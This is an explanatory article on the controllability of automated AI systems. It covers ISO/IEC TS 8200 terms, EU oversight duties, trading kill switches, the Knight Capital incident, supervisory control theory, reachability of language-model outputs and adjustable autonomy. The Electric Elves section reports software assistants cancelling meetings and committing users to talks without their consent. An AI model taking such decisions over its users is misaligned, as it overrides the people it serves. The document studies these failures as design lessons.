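# Controllability of Automated AI Systems: Designing and Testing the Transfer of Control Between Machines and People

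## What controllability means

Controllability is the property of an AI system that lets a person, or some other agent outside the system, intervene in what it does. For example, a driver may take the wheel back from an automated car, an office worker may halt a program halfway through booking a trip, or a remote operator may steer a stuck delivery robot. Because these systems normally run without help, the transfer of control from machine to person, and often back again, has to be designed and tested beforehand.

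The usual definition of controllability comes from the joint AI committee of two standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The committee's 2022 vocabulary, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989), defines the term in one sentence. In April 2024 the committee published a separate document on controllability, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200).

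The committee's reason for the second document was that people can be unsure how an AI system will behave. In the original statement of purpose, ISO/IEC attributed this uncertainty to deep neural networks, whose outputs lack a full explanation. The ability to step in becomes more valuable when nobody can prove in advance that a machine will act as expected.

### A system that something else controls

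In the 2022 vocabulary, controllability is a property that "allows a human or another external agent to intervene in the system's functioning". *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page of the same committee by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3, uses the same wording, as does an early draft of TS 8200 that appears next to it. In the published TS 8200, the committee replaced "a human or another external agent" with "a controller", which it defined as an authorised human or another external agent that performs a control. Because a human controller must be authorised, a robot is not more controllable in the 2024 sense if a thief can break into its radio link and intervene in its functioning.

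ISO/IEC does not require a controller to be a person. It allows for an external agent that learns its control logic through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial and reward.

The committee takes the phrase "external agent" to imply that an AI system does not control itself. A controllable AI system is therefore a system of systems, in which one part provides the AI and another provides the controllability. In a delivery robot, the first part would be the navigation model that picks a path along the pavement, and the second would be the software and circuitry that receive an operator's commands and can cut the motors. "External" has to mean external to the AI part, since both parts may sit in the same casing. Designers can use this division to check whether the stop command depends on the AI part. If the command passes through the navigation model on its way to the brakes,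 a fault in the model can also disable the brakes.

The robot can still be called automated. ISO/IEC (2022) calls a system automated if it functions without human intervention under specified conditions, which leaves room for intervention under others. It reserves "autonomous" for a system that can change its own intended domain of use or its goal without external intervention, control or oversight. A system that operates under such constraints is "heteronomous". Many machines that their makers call autonomous are, by these definitions, only automated.

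### The two conditions

According to ISO/IEC, a system can achieve controllability if it can represent its states to a controller, and can accept and execute instructions from the controller that change its state. A state is a stage or phase of operation, such as driving, waiting at a kerb or charging, together with its internal parameters and outward signs. These conditions fit the engineering sense of "control" that the committee adopts, which is monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output, and correcting the system when the two differ.

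A small wheeled robot that carries groceries along pavements might drive itself, with an operator in an office helping when it gets stuck. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) lists what such remote control needs: a qualified operator, monitoring information and two-way communication links. The links carry the robot's reports to the operator and the operator's instructions to the robot.

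Suppose the video freezes while the command channel stays up. The robot would still obey an order to stop, turn or reverse, but the operator sees the pavement as it was ten seconds ago and cannot tell which order to give. Reversing might free the robot or push it into a pram. Even with plenty of live data, the operator may not know the robot is stuck on a kerb if it reports "driving" because its wheels are turning. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, makes a similar point about a car that parks itself too close to a tree. The driver could take over, but Herrmann argues that she should also know whether the car lacks a suitable sensor for the situation or is misreading its data.

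An operator can know exactly what a system is doing and still be unable to control it. Suppose the operator sees a robot rolling towards the road and presses stop, but the robot keeps rolling. The message may never have arrived, or the software may have discarded it. The software may also have accepted the instruction, but a worn brake prevented the robot from executing it. Herrmann treats the powers of review and intervention as inseparable because a person who sees something going wrong has to be able to react.

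Neither condition mentions time, so a robot that stops forty seconds after the command still counts as having accepted and executed it. The introduction to TS 8200 states that a transfer of control should ideally happen within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, with little interruption to either side, but it leaves the designer to define "reasonable". For a robot near a road, setting the time limit is most of the problem.

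The committee also calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, and the dead command channel shows why. A company can give a trained operator full authority to stop any robot in the fleet, but she cannot stop a robot that does not receive her commands. Controllability does not guarantee oversight, however. Even a robot that fully meets both conditions goes unsupervised while its operator watches another screen.

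### The vocabulary of a transfer

TS 8200 has a term for each piece of an intervention. The definitions below follow ISO/IEC closely; the robot examples are illustrations.

| Term | Meaning | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | An authorised human or other external agent that performs a control | The remote operator on shift |
| Control point | A part of the system's interface where a controller can apply control: a function, a physical facility such as a switch, or a subsystem that receives signals | The stop button on the lid; the function that sets the route; the receiver for steering commands |
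| Span of control | The subset of control points on which a controller can apply control for a specific purpose | Steering and speed, for getting round a parked van, without the lid lock |
| Engagement of control | The process in which a controller takes over a set of control points, sometimes with a confirmation | The operator accepts, and her screen confirms that she has steering and speed |
| Disengagement of control | The process in which a controller releases a set of control points | The robot's control software lets go of steering and speed |
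| Transfer of control | The change of the controller that performs control over the system, with engagement and disengagement as its two halves | Steering and speed pass from the software to the operator |
| Safe state | A state that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control | In its bay, with the link working |
| Out of control state | An unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions | Rolling downhill with a dead radio |

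"Handover" is a common synonym for transfer.

The committee adds in a note that a transfer hands over the control points but does not entail applying any control. If the robot is heading for the kerb at walking pace when the operator engages, it is still heading for the kerb when the transfer is complete, because she has not yet touched the steering. A log entry of when control passed therefore does not show when anyone braked. Anyone who quotes a "handover time" has to say whether it ends when the person takes over the control points or when the machine's behaviour changes.

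If an AI system does not control itself, these definitions leave unclear who releases the control points when a person takes over from it. In its original statement of purpose, ISO/IEC described a transfer between an AI system and a human or another external agent. The published definition refers to control points passing "between agents". The simplest reading, which the table uses, is that the part of the product that realises controllability holds the points while no person does.

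An unsafe state is any state that is not safe, and the committee counts uncertain states as unsafe. When the robot's video freezes, the robot may well be moving along a clear pavement, but it is in an unsafe state until someone can establish otherwise. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to let it continue. The robot is not in an out of control state, though, because it would still carry out commands. The word "feasible" narrows that term further, so a wheeled robot that fails to climb a staircase on command has not gone out of control.

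A system can be stable and still unsafe. TS 8200 defines stability separately, as the degree to which a system's parameters and observable characteristics stay the same over a period, so a robot parked on a level crossing is stable. Under a strict reading of the definition of a safe state, even a robot that has stopped in a quiet corner with a dead radio doesn't qualify, because nobody can control it any more. Many engineers would call that robot safe, and the disagreement matters when someone has to choose what a machine should do if its link drops.

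### Other things people call controllability

The oldest technical meaning of controllability comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time. IEEE's *Controllability* credits Rudolf Kalman with the first formal treatment, in 1960. By Kalman's definition, quoted in Gilbert (1963), a system is controllable if some control action can take it from any initial state to any desired state in finite time. A linear system can be written as dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where x lists the n state variables, u is the input, and the matrices A and B describe how the state evolves and how the input acts on it. It is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, which means that the input can reach every dimension of the state, directly or through the system's own motion.

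For example, a cart on a straight track is controllable. Its state is its position and speed, and the input is a push. The push changes speed directly and position only through speed, so B = (0, 1) and AB = (1, 0). These columns are independent, so the rank is 2, which equals the number of state variables. If the state also includes the temperature of the groceries on board, which drifts with the weather and is unaffected by any push, there are three state variables but the rank is still 2, so the system is no longer controllable.

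A system can have Kalman's property without the ISO/IEC property, or the reverse. The cart with warming groceries fails Kalman's test, but an operator with good information about its state and a working stop command can still intervene. Another cart may pass the test but have a motor wired only to its own computer, with no control point for anyone else. The two properties are still related. Control theorists pair controllability with observability, which concerns whether a system's state shows up in its outputs. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that input and output relations determine only the part of a linear system that is both controllable and observable. The two conditions in TS 8200 are rough versions of these two properties, combined under the single name "controllability".

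In the car industry, ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, defines controllability as the ability to avoid a specified harm through the timely reactions of the people involved, possibly with support from external measures. FAME's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy of automated mobility, explains that these people can include passengers and people near the vehicle as well as the driver. Engineers grade this ability from C0 to C3 and combine the grade with severity and exposure to rate a hazard. If the standard covered the grocery robot, pedestrians' ability to step round it easily would improve its controllability rating, even if the robot had no remote link.

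*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) argues that the classes presuppose an attentive driver and so cannot apply directly to vehicles without one. It quotes a narrower wording of the definition, with "the driver" in place of "the persons involved". The paper proposes that harm should still be avoided within a deadline, but by the vehicle's own fallback system instead of a driver. It also adds a measure of how well other road users can anticipate the vehicle. ISO lists the vocabulary part of the standard, *Road vehicles* (2018), as due for revision.

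Software engineers use a third meaning. ISO/IEC 25059, *Quality model for AI systems* (2023), defines "user controllability" as the degree to which a user can intervene appropriately and in good time while an AI system is working. As a sub-characteristic of usability, it comes in degrees, and it includes timeliness, which the TS 8200 conditions leave out. The committee behind TS 8200 says that 25059 emphasises the interface, while its own document is more about the functions that make control possible. A robot that accepts every necessary command but has its stop button three menus deep would have those functions and still score badly on user controllability.

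The 2023 quality model also includes "intervenability", the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm or hazard. ISO/IEC says the key is to make it possible to observe the system's state and move the system from an unsafe state to a safe one. Herrmann uses the same word for the ability to make temporary exceptions, such as pausing a self-parking car while children walk past, after which the automation resumes. He does not count an emergency stop that ends the process as an intervention, although it could prevent harm as the quality model requires.

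In risk management, "control" can also mean something looser, an organisation's ability to restrict activities it has identified as sources of risk. A company may have many documented risk controls and still have a robot that nobody can stop. ISO/IEC TS 8200 explicitly excludes this sense of the word.

### What kind of document TS 8200 is

TS 8200 is a technical specification, which ranks below a full International Standard. ISO publishes technical specifications on subjects where the work is still developing or where agreement on a full standard may come later. The committee describes the document as "primarily intended as a guidance" for design and use. Manufacturers don't have to follow it unless a contract or law requires it.

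ISO/IEC softened the wording before publication. In the statement of purpose, it wrote that a transfer "should be easily executable" and that designers should consider the exact points where transfer has to be possible. In the published introduction, a transfer "ideally" stays within reasonable limits, and designers "can" consider those points. ISO's drafters use "should" for a recommendation and "can" for a possibility, so the change affects the meaning, though it may be due as much to ISO's rules for introductions as to a change of mind.

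A free preview includes the contents list, the introduction, all the definitions and the start of clause 5, which sets out the concept and the two conditions. Clauses 6 to 9 are available only in the full 34-page document, which ISO/IEC sells for 159 Swiss francs. The headings of these clauses cover the characteristics of control and its transfer, requirements and levels of controllability, design and implementation, and verification and validation. The full 2022 vocabulary is free.

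In July 2026 ISO's catalogue listed the first edition of ISO/IEC TS 8200 with no revision or successor, and in August the British Standards Institution listed the specification as current. The first change may come from ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard from which TS 8200 takes its definition of controllability. The British catalogue listed that standard as under review in July 2026.

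## Specifying states, control points and requirements

Before anyone can build a system that meets the two conditions, someone has to specify what a controller must be able to see and change. The law sets some of these requirements.

### Duties in law and in standards

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems. This category includes AI for certain uses in areas such as employment, education, policing and critical infrastructure, and some AI inside products already covered by EU safety law. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated in July 2026, the maker must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The left column below summarizes what the overseer must be able to do, and the right column gives one way to turn each duty into a specification.

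| The overseer must be able to | The designer has to write down |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies | The states that the system reports, including the faulty ones |
| Stay aware of the human tendency to over-rely on its output | Training and screen design, since no machine state corresponds to this |
| Interpret its output correctly | The meaning of every reported signal |
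| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A control point for refusing each kind of output, and a way to undo it |
| Intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure | A stop control point, and the safe state it leads to |

Two of these duties, making outputs reversible and providing a stop function, are harder than they look. A recruiter can reverse an AI system's ranking of applicants only until she sends the rejection letters, so the specification must state how long each output stays reversible. The stop function must halt the system "in a safe state", so a button that freezes a robot on a level crossing would not meet the requirement.

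Article 14 requires measures that suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, but it sets no deadline in seconds. The maker can build the measures in or identify them for the organisation using the system to put in place. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a name, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the user acts on it, although national or EU law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

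The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The standards and official guidelines that would tell companies how to comply are still in preparation, which another firm's summary, COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives as a practical reason for the delay.

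The forthcoming ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, extends TS 8200 to human control and monitoring. One page of ISO's catalogue lists it as a final draft in an eight-week vote, while another lists it as "under publication", with up to seven weeks of production left.

The European standard is further behind. In February 2026, the German engineering association VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) still named part 1 of EN 18229 as the standard that would turn Article 14 into engineering measures. By the summer, oversight had its own part, part 3, and the British draft, BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), came out on 30 July. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, part 3 will contain requirements as well as guidance, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market.

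Financial regulators acted earlier and were more exact. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), usually called RTS 6, requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues they use. It calls this "kill functionality". A firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is behind each order, since otherwise it could not choose which orders to cancel. Its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event.

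Firms asked whether the kill function had to be a single button. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, answered in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a mix of switches and procedures is enough, as long as a single decision can withdraw all orders or any subset of them. Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, and it does not by itself stop an algorithm from sending new orders. RTS 6 therefore separately requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorder in the market.

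### Writing down the states

A first list of states for the grocery robot might be "parked", "driving", "waiting for help" and "broken". ISO/IEC TS 8200 makes four recommendations for such a list. Every state should mean something to the system's business logic, so "waiting at the customer's door" qualifies, but "battery between 61 and 64 per cent" probably doesn't. A state should also last long enough for people to test it and act on it, which rules out "about to brake" if that lasts a twentieth of a second.

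The other two recommendations are that qualified people should be able to observe the state through technical means such as logs and debugging tools, and that a defined set of operations should put the system into it, so that a tester can produce the state when she needs it. She can produce "driving with a weak link" by turning down the transmitter. "Unsure whether the object ahead is a child" is harder to produce. She can stage scenes with a dummy and a pushchair, but no command puts the navigation model into that state.

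ISO/IEC also suggests classifying states as safe or unsafe, and separately by whether the system is operating as specified. These classifications are independent: a robot sitting in its bay with a burnt-out motor has failed but is safe, while a robot driving towards a toddler at its permitted speed is unsafe even though its specification allows this.

The committee describes a set of states as a possible mapping from a continuous space of parameters to a discrete one. This is easy for a lift, since the doors are open or shut and the car is at a floor or between floors. It is harder for a learned navigation model, which may hold millions of numbers, none of them labelled "lost". The designer has to pick something measurable, perhaps a confidence score between 0 and 1, and decide that anything below 0.8 counts as "needs help".

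If the score hovers around the 0.8 threshold, the robot enters and leaves "needs help" several times a second, too quickly for the state to be useful. Engineers usually fix this with two thresholds, so that the robot might enter the state below 0.7 and leave it only above 0.85. A worse problem is a model that scores 0.95 while it mistakes a canal for a wet road, because the operator sees "driving normally" until the robot drives into the water. Retraining can also shift the scores, so that 0.8 means something different after an update.

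More measurements would describe the model better, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten quantities with five bands each give 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, possible states, which is too many to test or to show to an operator.

A practical approach is to build most of the state model from the untrained parts of the system: the wheels, the brake, the radio link and the software that records who has control. These have few possible values, and ordinary circuits can measure them. The resulting list of states is short and testable, but it does not cover the canal. To include the canal, the designer still needs an imperfect signal from the model or an independent sensor that detects water.

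### Who may touch what

Once the states exist, the designer can list the control points and say who may use each. For the robot, the list might begin like this:

| Control point | Who may use it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Stop button on the lid | Anyone nearby | Stops the wheels, cannot restart them |
| Remote stop | Any operator on shift, and the robot's safety software | Available whenever the link works |
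| Steering and speed | The one operator who has engaged control | Walking pace |
| Restart after a stop | A designated operator | Only after checking the video |
| Speed limits and alarm thresholds | Two named engineers | In the depot, with a log entry |

For the first row, the company needs to decide whether to authorise the public to stop its robots. TS 8200 requires a human controller to be authorised, so a passer-by who presses the button is a controller only with that authorisation. The company should probably give it, because the person next to the robot may see a danger that the camera misses, although people could then also stop the robot for fun.

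In this design, many people can stop the robot but few can restart it. The European Commission's RTS 6 has a similar asymmetry. Trading firms must count how often an algorithm has applied its strategy. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off, and only a designated member of staff can turn it back on.

The trading rules also separate use of a system from authority over its limits. Where a firm gives clients direct electronic access to a market, clients send the orders but only the firm may set or change the limits on them. The trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk function may both monitor it. An independent risk function must not report to the trader and must have the authority to challenge the trader. Compliance staff need constant contact with whoever can use the kill function, or direct access to it. A trader whose strategy is losing money has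 an incentive to let it run longer, so someone without that incentive should be able to stop it.

The span of control depends on the purpose. To end a delivery after a theft, an operator may need control of the lid lock and the route but not the steering. If two operators hold overlapping spans, the specification must also define whose command takes priority. A safe default is for a stop command to override all others.

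Once the states, control points and people are specified, a requirement can be written as one testable sentence: "While the robot is driving with a working link, any operator on shift can press remote stop; the wheels stop within one second and her screen confirms it within two." A tester can check each part of that sentence, but could check little in a requirement such as "the operator shall have full control at all times".

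### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the order router at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes. The router was an automated program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes the incident. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

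Days earlier, a technician had copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. The new code reused a software flag that had once switched on Power Peg, an abandoned function that was still on the eighth server. Power Peg had originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when a customer's order was full. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the old code, so when flagged orders arrived, the eighth server could not detect when they were full and stop.

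The router produced about 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion in unwanted holdings in some stocks and about $3.15 billion in short positions (shares it had sold but did not own) in others. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff had plenty of data but could not tell from it what state the router was in. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in a holding account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where a given position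 came from. Another part of Knight's system had detected that the customers' orders were filled, but that information never reached the router.

Knight also had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned. Its technologists looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, so incoming orders activated Power Peg there too. The SEC found that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system and had none. It did not find that disconnecting the router was technically impossible.

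A European-style kill function might have limited the damage if someone had used it early, but it cancels unexecuted orders, and Knight's losses came from executed ones. An automatic limit suits this failure better because it does not depend on a person working out what is wrong. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for the router. It paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

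### Checking a rule before building it

Knight had a limit, but nothing enforced it. For a system with a small number of states, a designer can check in advance whether a rule is enforceable, using a method that Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s. Their supervisory control theory treats a machine, called the plant, as a source of events. A supervisor observes the events and can disable some of them, called controllable events. The set of uncontrollable events, which it cannot disable, is written Σu.

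Let L be the set of all sequences of events that the plant can produce, and K the set of sequences that the designer is willing to accept. K̄ contains every sequence in K together with all its beginnings. The specification K is controllable if

K̄Σu ∩ L ⊆ K̄.

This condition means that if an uncontrollable event can occur in the plant after an acceptable beginning, the resulting sequence must also be acceptable. *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition* (2016) explains that no uncontrollable event can "push" the system outside K. Its example is a machine that can break during use, so any specification that doesn't allow for a breakdown fails the condition.

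Now take the robot and the rule "never move without a controller". Suppose that a controller is present exactly when the radio link is up. Four states are enough:

| State | Start | Stop | Link drops | Link returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked (still, link up) | Driving | – | Stranded | – |
| Driving (moving, link up) | – | Parked | Loose | – |
| Stranded (still, link down) | Loose | – | – | Parked |
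| Loose (moving, link down) | – | Stranded | – | Driving |

Each cell gives the state that follows the event. The supervisor can disable "start" and "stop", but it cannot prevent the link from dropping or returning. The robot begins parked, and K consists of all sequences that never reach Loose.

The robot can enter Loose in two ways. A stranded robot can start, but the supervisor can disable "start" in that state. A driving robot can lose its link, which is an uncontrollable event, so no supervisor can prevent it. The rule therefore fails the test, because "start" is acceptable but "start, link drops" ends in Loose. Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, note that every specification has a largest controllable part. For this rule, that part contains only sequences in which the robot never starts.

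In the original theory, the supervisor can't force the "stop" that the table lists in the Loose state, because it can only forbid events, and the plant determines which of the remaining events occurs. Reniers and Cai add events that a supervisor can force, and a forced event pre-empts the others. Even this doesn't help directly, because the robot is already in the forbidden state by the time the link has dropped. The supervisor could force a stop just before the drop, but nothing signals that a drop is coming. It would therefore have to stop the robot every time it started, which would satisfy the formal requirement but prevent the robot from delivering any groceries.

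Changing the robot's brake fixes this. Suppose a spring holds the brake on unless a live signal from the link keeps it off. The robot then stops automatically when the link drops, so the entry for Driving under "link drops" changes from Loose to Stranded. The only uncontrollable moves from acceptable states are now Parked to Stranded, Driving to Stranded, and Stranded to Parked. None of them reaches Loose, so the rule holds as long as "start" is disabled in Stranded.

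The repaired table treats the stop as instantaneous, but a robot that moves at 1.5 metres per second, takes half a second to notice the loss and then brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared will travel another 1.5 metres. A realistic rule is "never move more than two metres without a controller". Forcing is useful here because the supervisor can brake after the loss and before the robot has travelled two metres. Reniers and Cai describe timed versions of the theory in which a forced event pre-empts the passage of time in this way.

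The supervisor must also be able to determine which state the robot is in. If the link drops silently while the robot is parked, the supervisor cannot distinguish Parked from Stranded, yet it has to allow "start" in one and disable it in the other. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) restates the general condition: a supervisor that observes only some events can enforce exactly K if and only if K is observable as well as controllable. If the link carried a regular signal and the supervisor treated its absence as a drop, it could tell the two states apart.

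The method proves properties of the table, but the table may be wrong. If the designer forgets that links can drop, the original robot passes the check. Knight's engineers would have had to include the event "old code starts running on one server" to learn anything from such a check, and nobody there knew that this could happen.

### Which outputs a prompt can reach

A large generative model has no table of four states. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) measures its controllability by sampling. It tests whether a user's inputs can bring the model's output to any desired value, regardless of the conversation's initial state. This is closer to Kalman's notion of controllability than to that of TS 8200.

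A conversation with an AI model can be treated as a control process. The opening text is the initial state, each later prompt is an input, and a scoring program turns each reply into a measurement, such as its formality from 0 to 1. The reachable set is the set of scores that some sequence of prompts can produce from a given opening. The model is controllable on a set of scores if prompts can produce every score in that set from any opening.

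Text comes in discrete pieces, so a model may never hit a formality of exactly 0.333. Cheng and colleagues therefore accept a margin of error and divide the scale into N bands. They ignore bands that the sampled prompts hit with a probability below some small p. To find all the others with confidence 1 − δ, they need at least m samples from each opening:

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)).

A second formula gives the number of openings. Suppose there are ten bands, p is 0.05, and a band has to be reachable from 90 per cent of openings. For an overall confidence of 95 per cent and a 5 per cent error bound, a workable choice is 64 openings with 198 samples each, or about 12,700 conversations. Three such attributes together give 1,000 combinations, and if p shrinks in proportion, the total rises to almost 1.9 million conversations. The number of combinations grows as it did with the robot's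 ten measurements, although Cheng and colleagues point out that real attributes often vary together, which reduces the number of bands. Where the count is still too high, they suggest using two bands, safe and unsafe.

Their experiments used fairly small models. In one, they asked three language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters for a story of a given formality, and after each miss told the model how formal its story was and how formal they wanted it to be. Without examples in the first prompt, none became fully controllable within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The feedback often made a model overshoot, from too casual to too formal.

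A model that can produce every score may still miss the one requested. Among Qwen models given no examples, control improved with size up to 14 billion parameters, but the largest still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores. Results also varied with the task. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing odd or even numbers on request, while the best image model in the study missed the requested number of objects, which ranged from 0 to 20, by 3.5 on average.

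The guarantees apply only to the chosen prompts, openings and scoring program. A different prompting style or model requires a new measurement. This matters most for outputs that nobody should be able to reach. If 198 ordinary prompts never produce such an output, ordinary prompts probably produce it rarely, but this result does not cover an attacker's prompts, which are not drawn from the same distribution. Cheng and colleagues list reachability under adversarial inputs as a possible future use.

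## Deciding when control should move

A specification can let any operator on shift stop a delivery robot, and one operator at a time steer it, without defining when the robot should ask an operator to take over. If the robot asks at every kerb, the company will need about one operator per robot, but a robot that never asks will stay stuck at the first locked gate until somebody complains. Computer scientists have studied this choice since the 1990s under the name "adjustable autonomy", and the rules they propose differ mainly in which drawbacks they take into account.

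### Rules that ask once

The expected utility of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. In 1999, Eric Horvitz and two co-authors proposed that a machine should transfer a decision to a person if doing so has a higher expected utility than letting the machine decide. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes how Horvitz applied decision theory in LookOut, a program that helped people manage their calendars. LookOut could act, do nothing or open a dialogue with the user, depending mainly on how likely the user was to want the action.

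For example, suppose scheduling a meeting is worth 10 if the user wants it and −8 if she doesn't. Asking first is worth 6 if she wants it and −2 if she doesn't, since the question interrupts her either way, and doing nothing is worth 0. If she wants the meeting with probability p, acting is worth 18p − 8 and asking is worth 8p − 2. The program should therefore do nothing while p is below 0.25, ask between 0.25 and 0.6, and act above 0.6.

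A cruder rule transfers control whenever the machine's uncertainty passes a threshold, whatever is at stake. Suppose a delivery robot assigns a 70 per cent probability to one of two charging bays being its own, and a 97 per cent probability to the dark strip ahead being a wet road rather than a canal. If it asks a person whenever the probability is below 90 per cent, it asks about the bay but drives onto the strip without asking. Suppose also that the loss is 1 for choosing the wrong bay, 1,000 for driving into the canal and 5 for asking. The expected loss from acting alone is then 0.3 for the bay and 30 for the strip, so under the expected-utility rule the robot would choose the bay itself and ask about the strip.

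Other designs transfer control whenever a mistake could do serious harm, or whenever the machine can't make the decision. All of these rules commit the machine to one choice and depend on the person answering promptly. LookOut's design, for example, didn't specify what to do if the user had left her desk.

### The Electric Elves

Scerri and colleagues learned the consequences of this omission from their own system, the Electric Elves, a set of software assistants for a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each member of the group had an assistant, called Friday, that could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for a talk and order lunch. Friday contacted its user through a workstation, a handheld computer or a phone.

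The hardest thing for Friday to judge was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. She usually knew better, but if Friday asked her, her colleagues had to wait in the meeting room until she answered.

In an early version, Friday learned two decision trees (branching sets of rules) from its user's past answers. One predicted what she would choose, and the other predicted whether she would want Friday to choose without her. Whenever the second tree predicted that she would want to decide herself, Friday waited indefinitely for her answer. People turned up for meetings and wasted their time, so the group changed Friday to act on its own after five minutes without an answer.

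The group then ran this version around the clock, and it made some serious mistakes. Milind Tambe's Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had over-generalised from its training examples. David Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time-out forced it to choose. Another Friday delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It applied a learned rule correctly, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else. Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give.

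Changing the length of the time-out would not have solved this, because a longer one keeps colleagues waiting and a shorter one forces more bad guesses.

### Strategies that take control back

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice with a transfer-of-control strategy. This is a conditional sequence of actions, each of which either transfers a decision to another decision-maker or changes what the agent's team expects of it. In the strategy H(5)A, the agent asks the human (H), gives her up to five minutes to answer, and decides itself (A) if she doesn't. D stands for a coordination change, such as postponing the meeting. Under HDHA, the agent asks the human, postpones the meeting, gives her more time to answer, and then decides itself if she still hasn't.

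In this notation, the first version of Friday followed H whenever it transferred a decision, and the version with a time-out followed H(5)A. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, Friday would be issuing only a takeover request at the start of those five minutes, meaning a signal for a person to take control. Scerri and colleagues call it a transfer, although they accept that the agent may have no confirmation that the user has read the message.

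Their model compares strategies by expected utility, using four elements:

- Decision quality, Q(t), is the expected value of a decision that a given person or agent makes at time t. It takes into account both the chance of a mistake and its cost.
- Response probability, P(t), is the probability density of a response at time t from whoever has the decision.
- Wait cost, W(t), is the cost to the team of having no decision until time t. It never falls as time passes, and it stops growing at some deadline.
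- A coordination change has a fixed cost c and a value v, the amount of time by which it sets the waiting clock back.

The expected utility of a strategy weights the worth of a decision at each moment by the chance that it comes then:

EU = ∫₀^∞ P(t) [Q(t) − W(t)] dt.

For a strategy in which the human has until time T and the agent then decides at once, the integral splits in two:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + [1 − ∫₀ᵀ P(t) dt] · [Q_A(T) − W(T)].

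The first part covers the cases in which she answers in time. The second multiplies the chance that she doesn't by the worth of the agent's own decision at T. If the agent makes a coordination change at time Δ, a decision at a later time t is worth

Q(t) − W(Δ) − [W(t − v) − W(Δ − v)] − c.

The team has already paid W(Δ). From then on, waiting costs what it would have cost v minutes earlier.

### How long to wait

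At the scheduled start of a meeting, an agent asks its user whether she is coming. Her decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 6. Her response time is exponentially distributed with a mean of five minutes, so her chance of answering in the next minute is the same however long she has already taken. Waiting t minutes reduces the value of the decision by 0.1t², which is 2.5 after five minutes and 10 after ten.

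If the agent acts alone at once, the result is worth 6. Waiting for ever is worth 10 minus the average wait cost, which is 0.1 × 50 = 5, so it is worth 5. For a wait of T minutes followed by the agent's own decision, the formula reduces to

EU = 5 + (1 + T)e^(−T/5).

This is highest at T = 4, at about 7.25. Asking and then taking the decision back does better than either one-shot choice.

If the agent's decision is worth −5, because a wrong guess would cancel an important meeting, the formula becomes 5 + (T − 10)e^(−T/5). The best wait is then 15 minutes, which gives a value of 5.25.

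| Strategy | Agent's decision worth 6 | Agent's decision worth −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 6 | −5 |
| Ask, act after 4 minutes | 7.25 | 2.30 |
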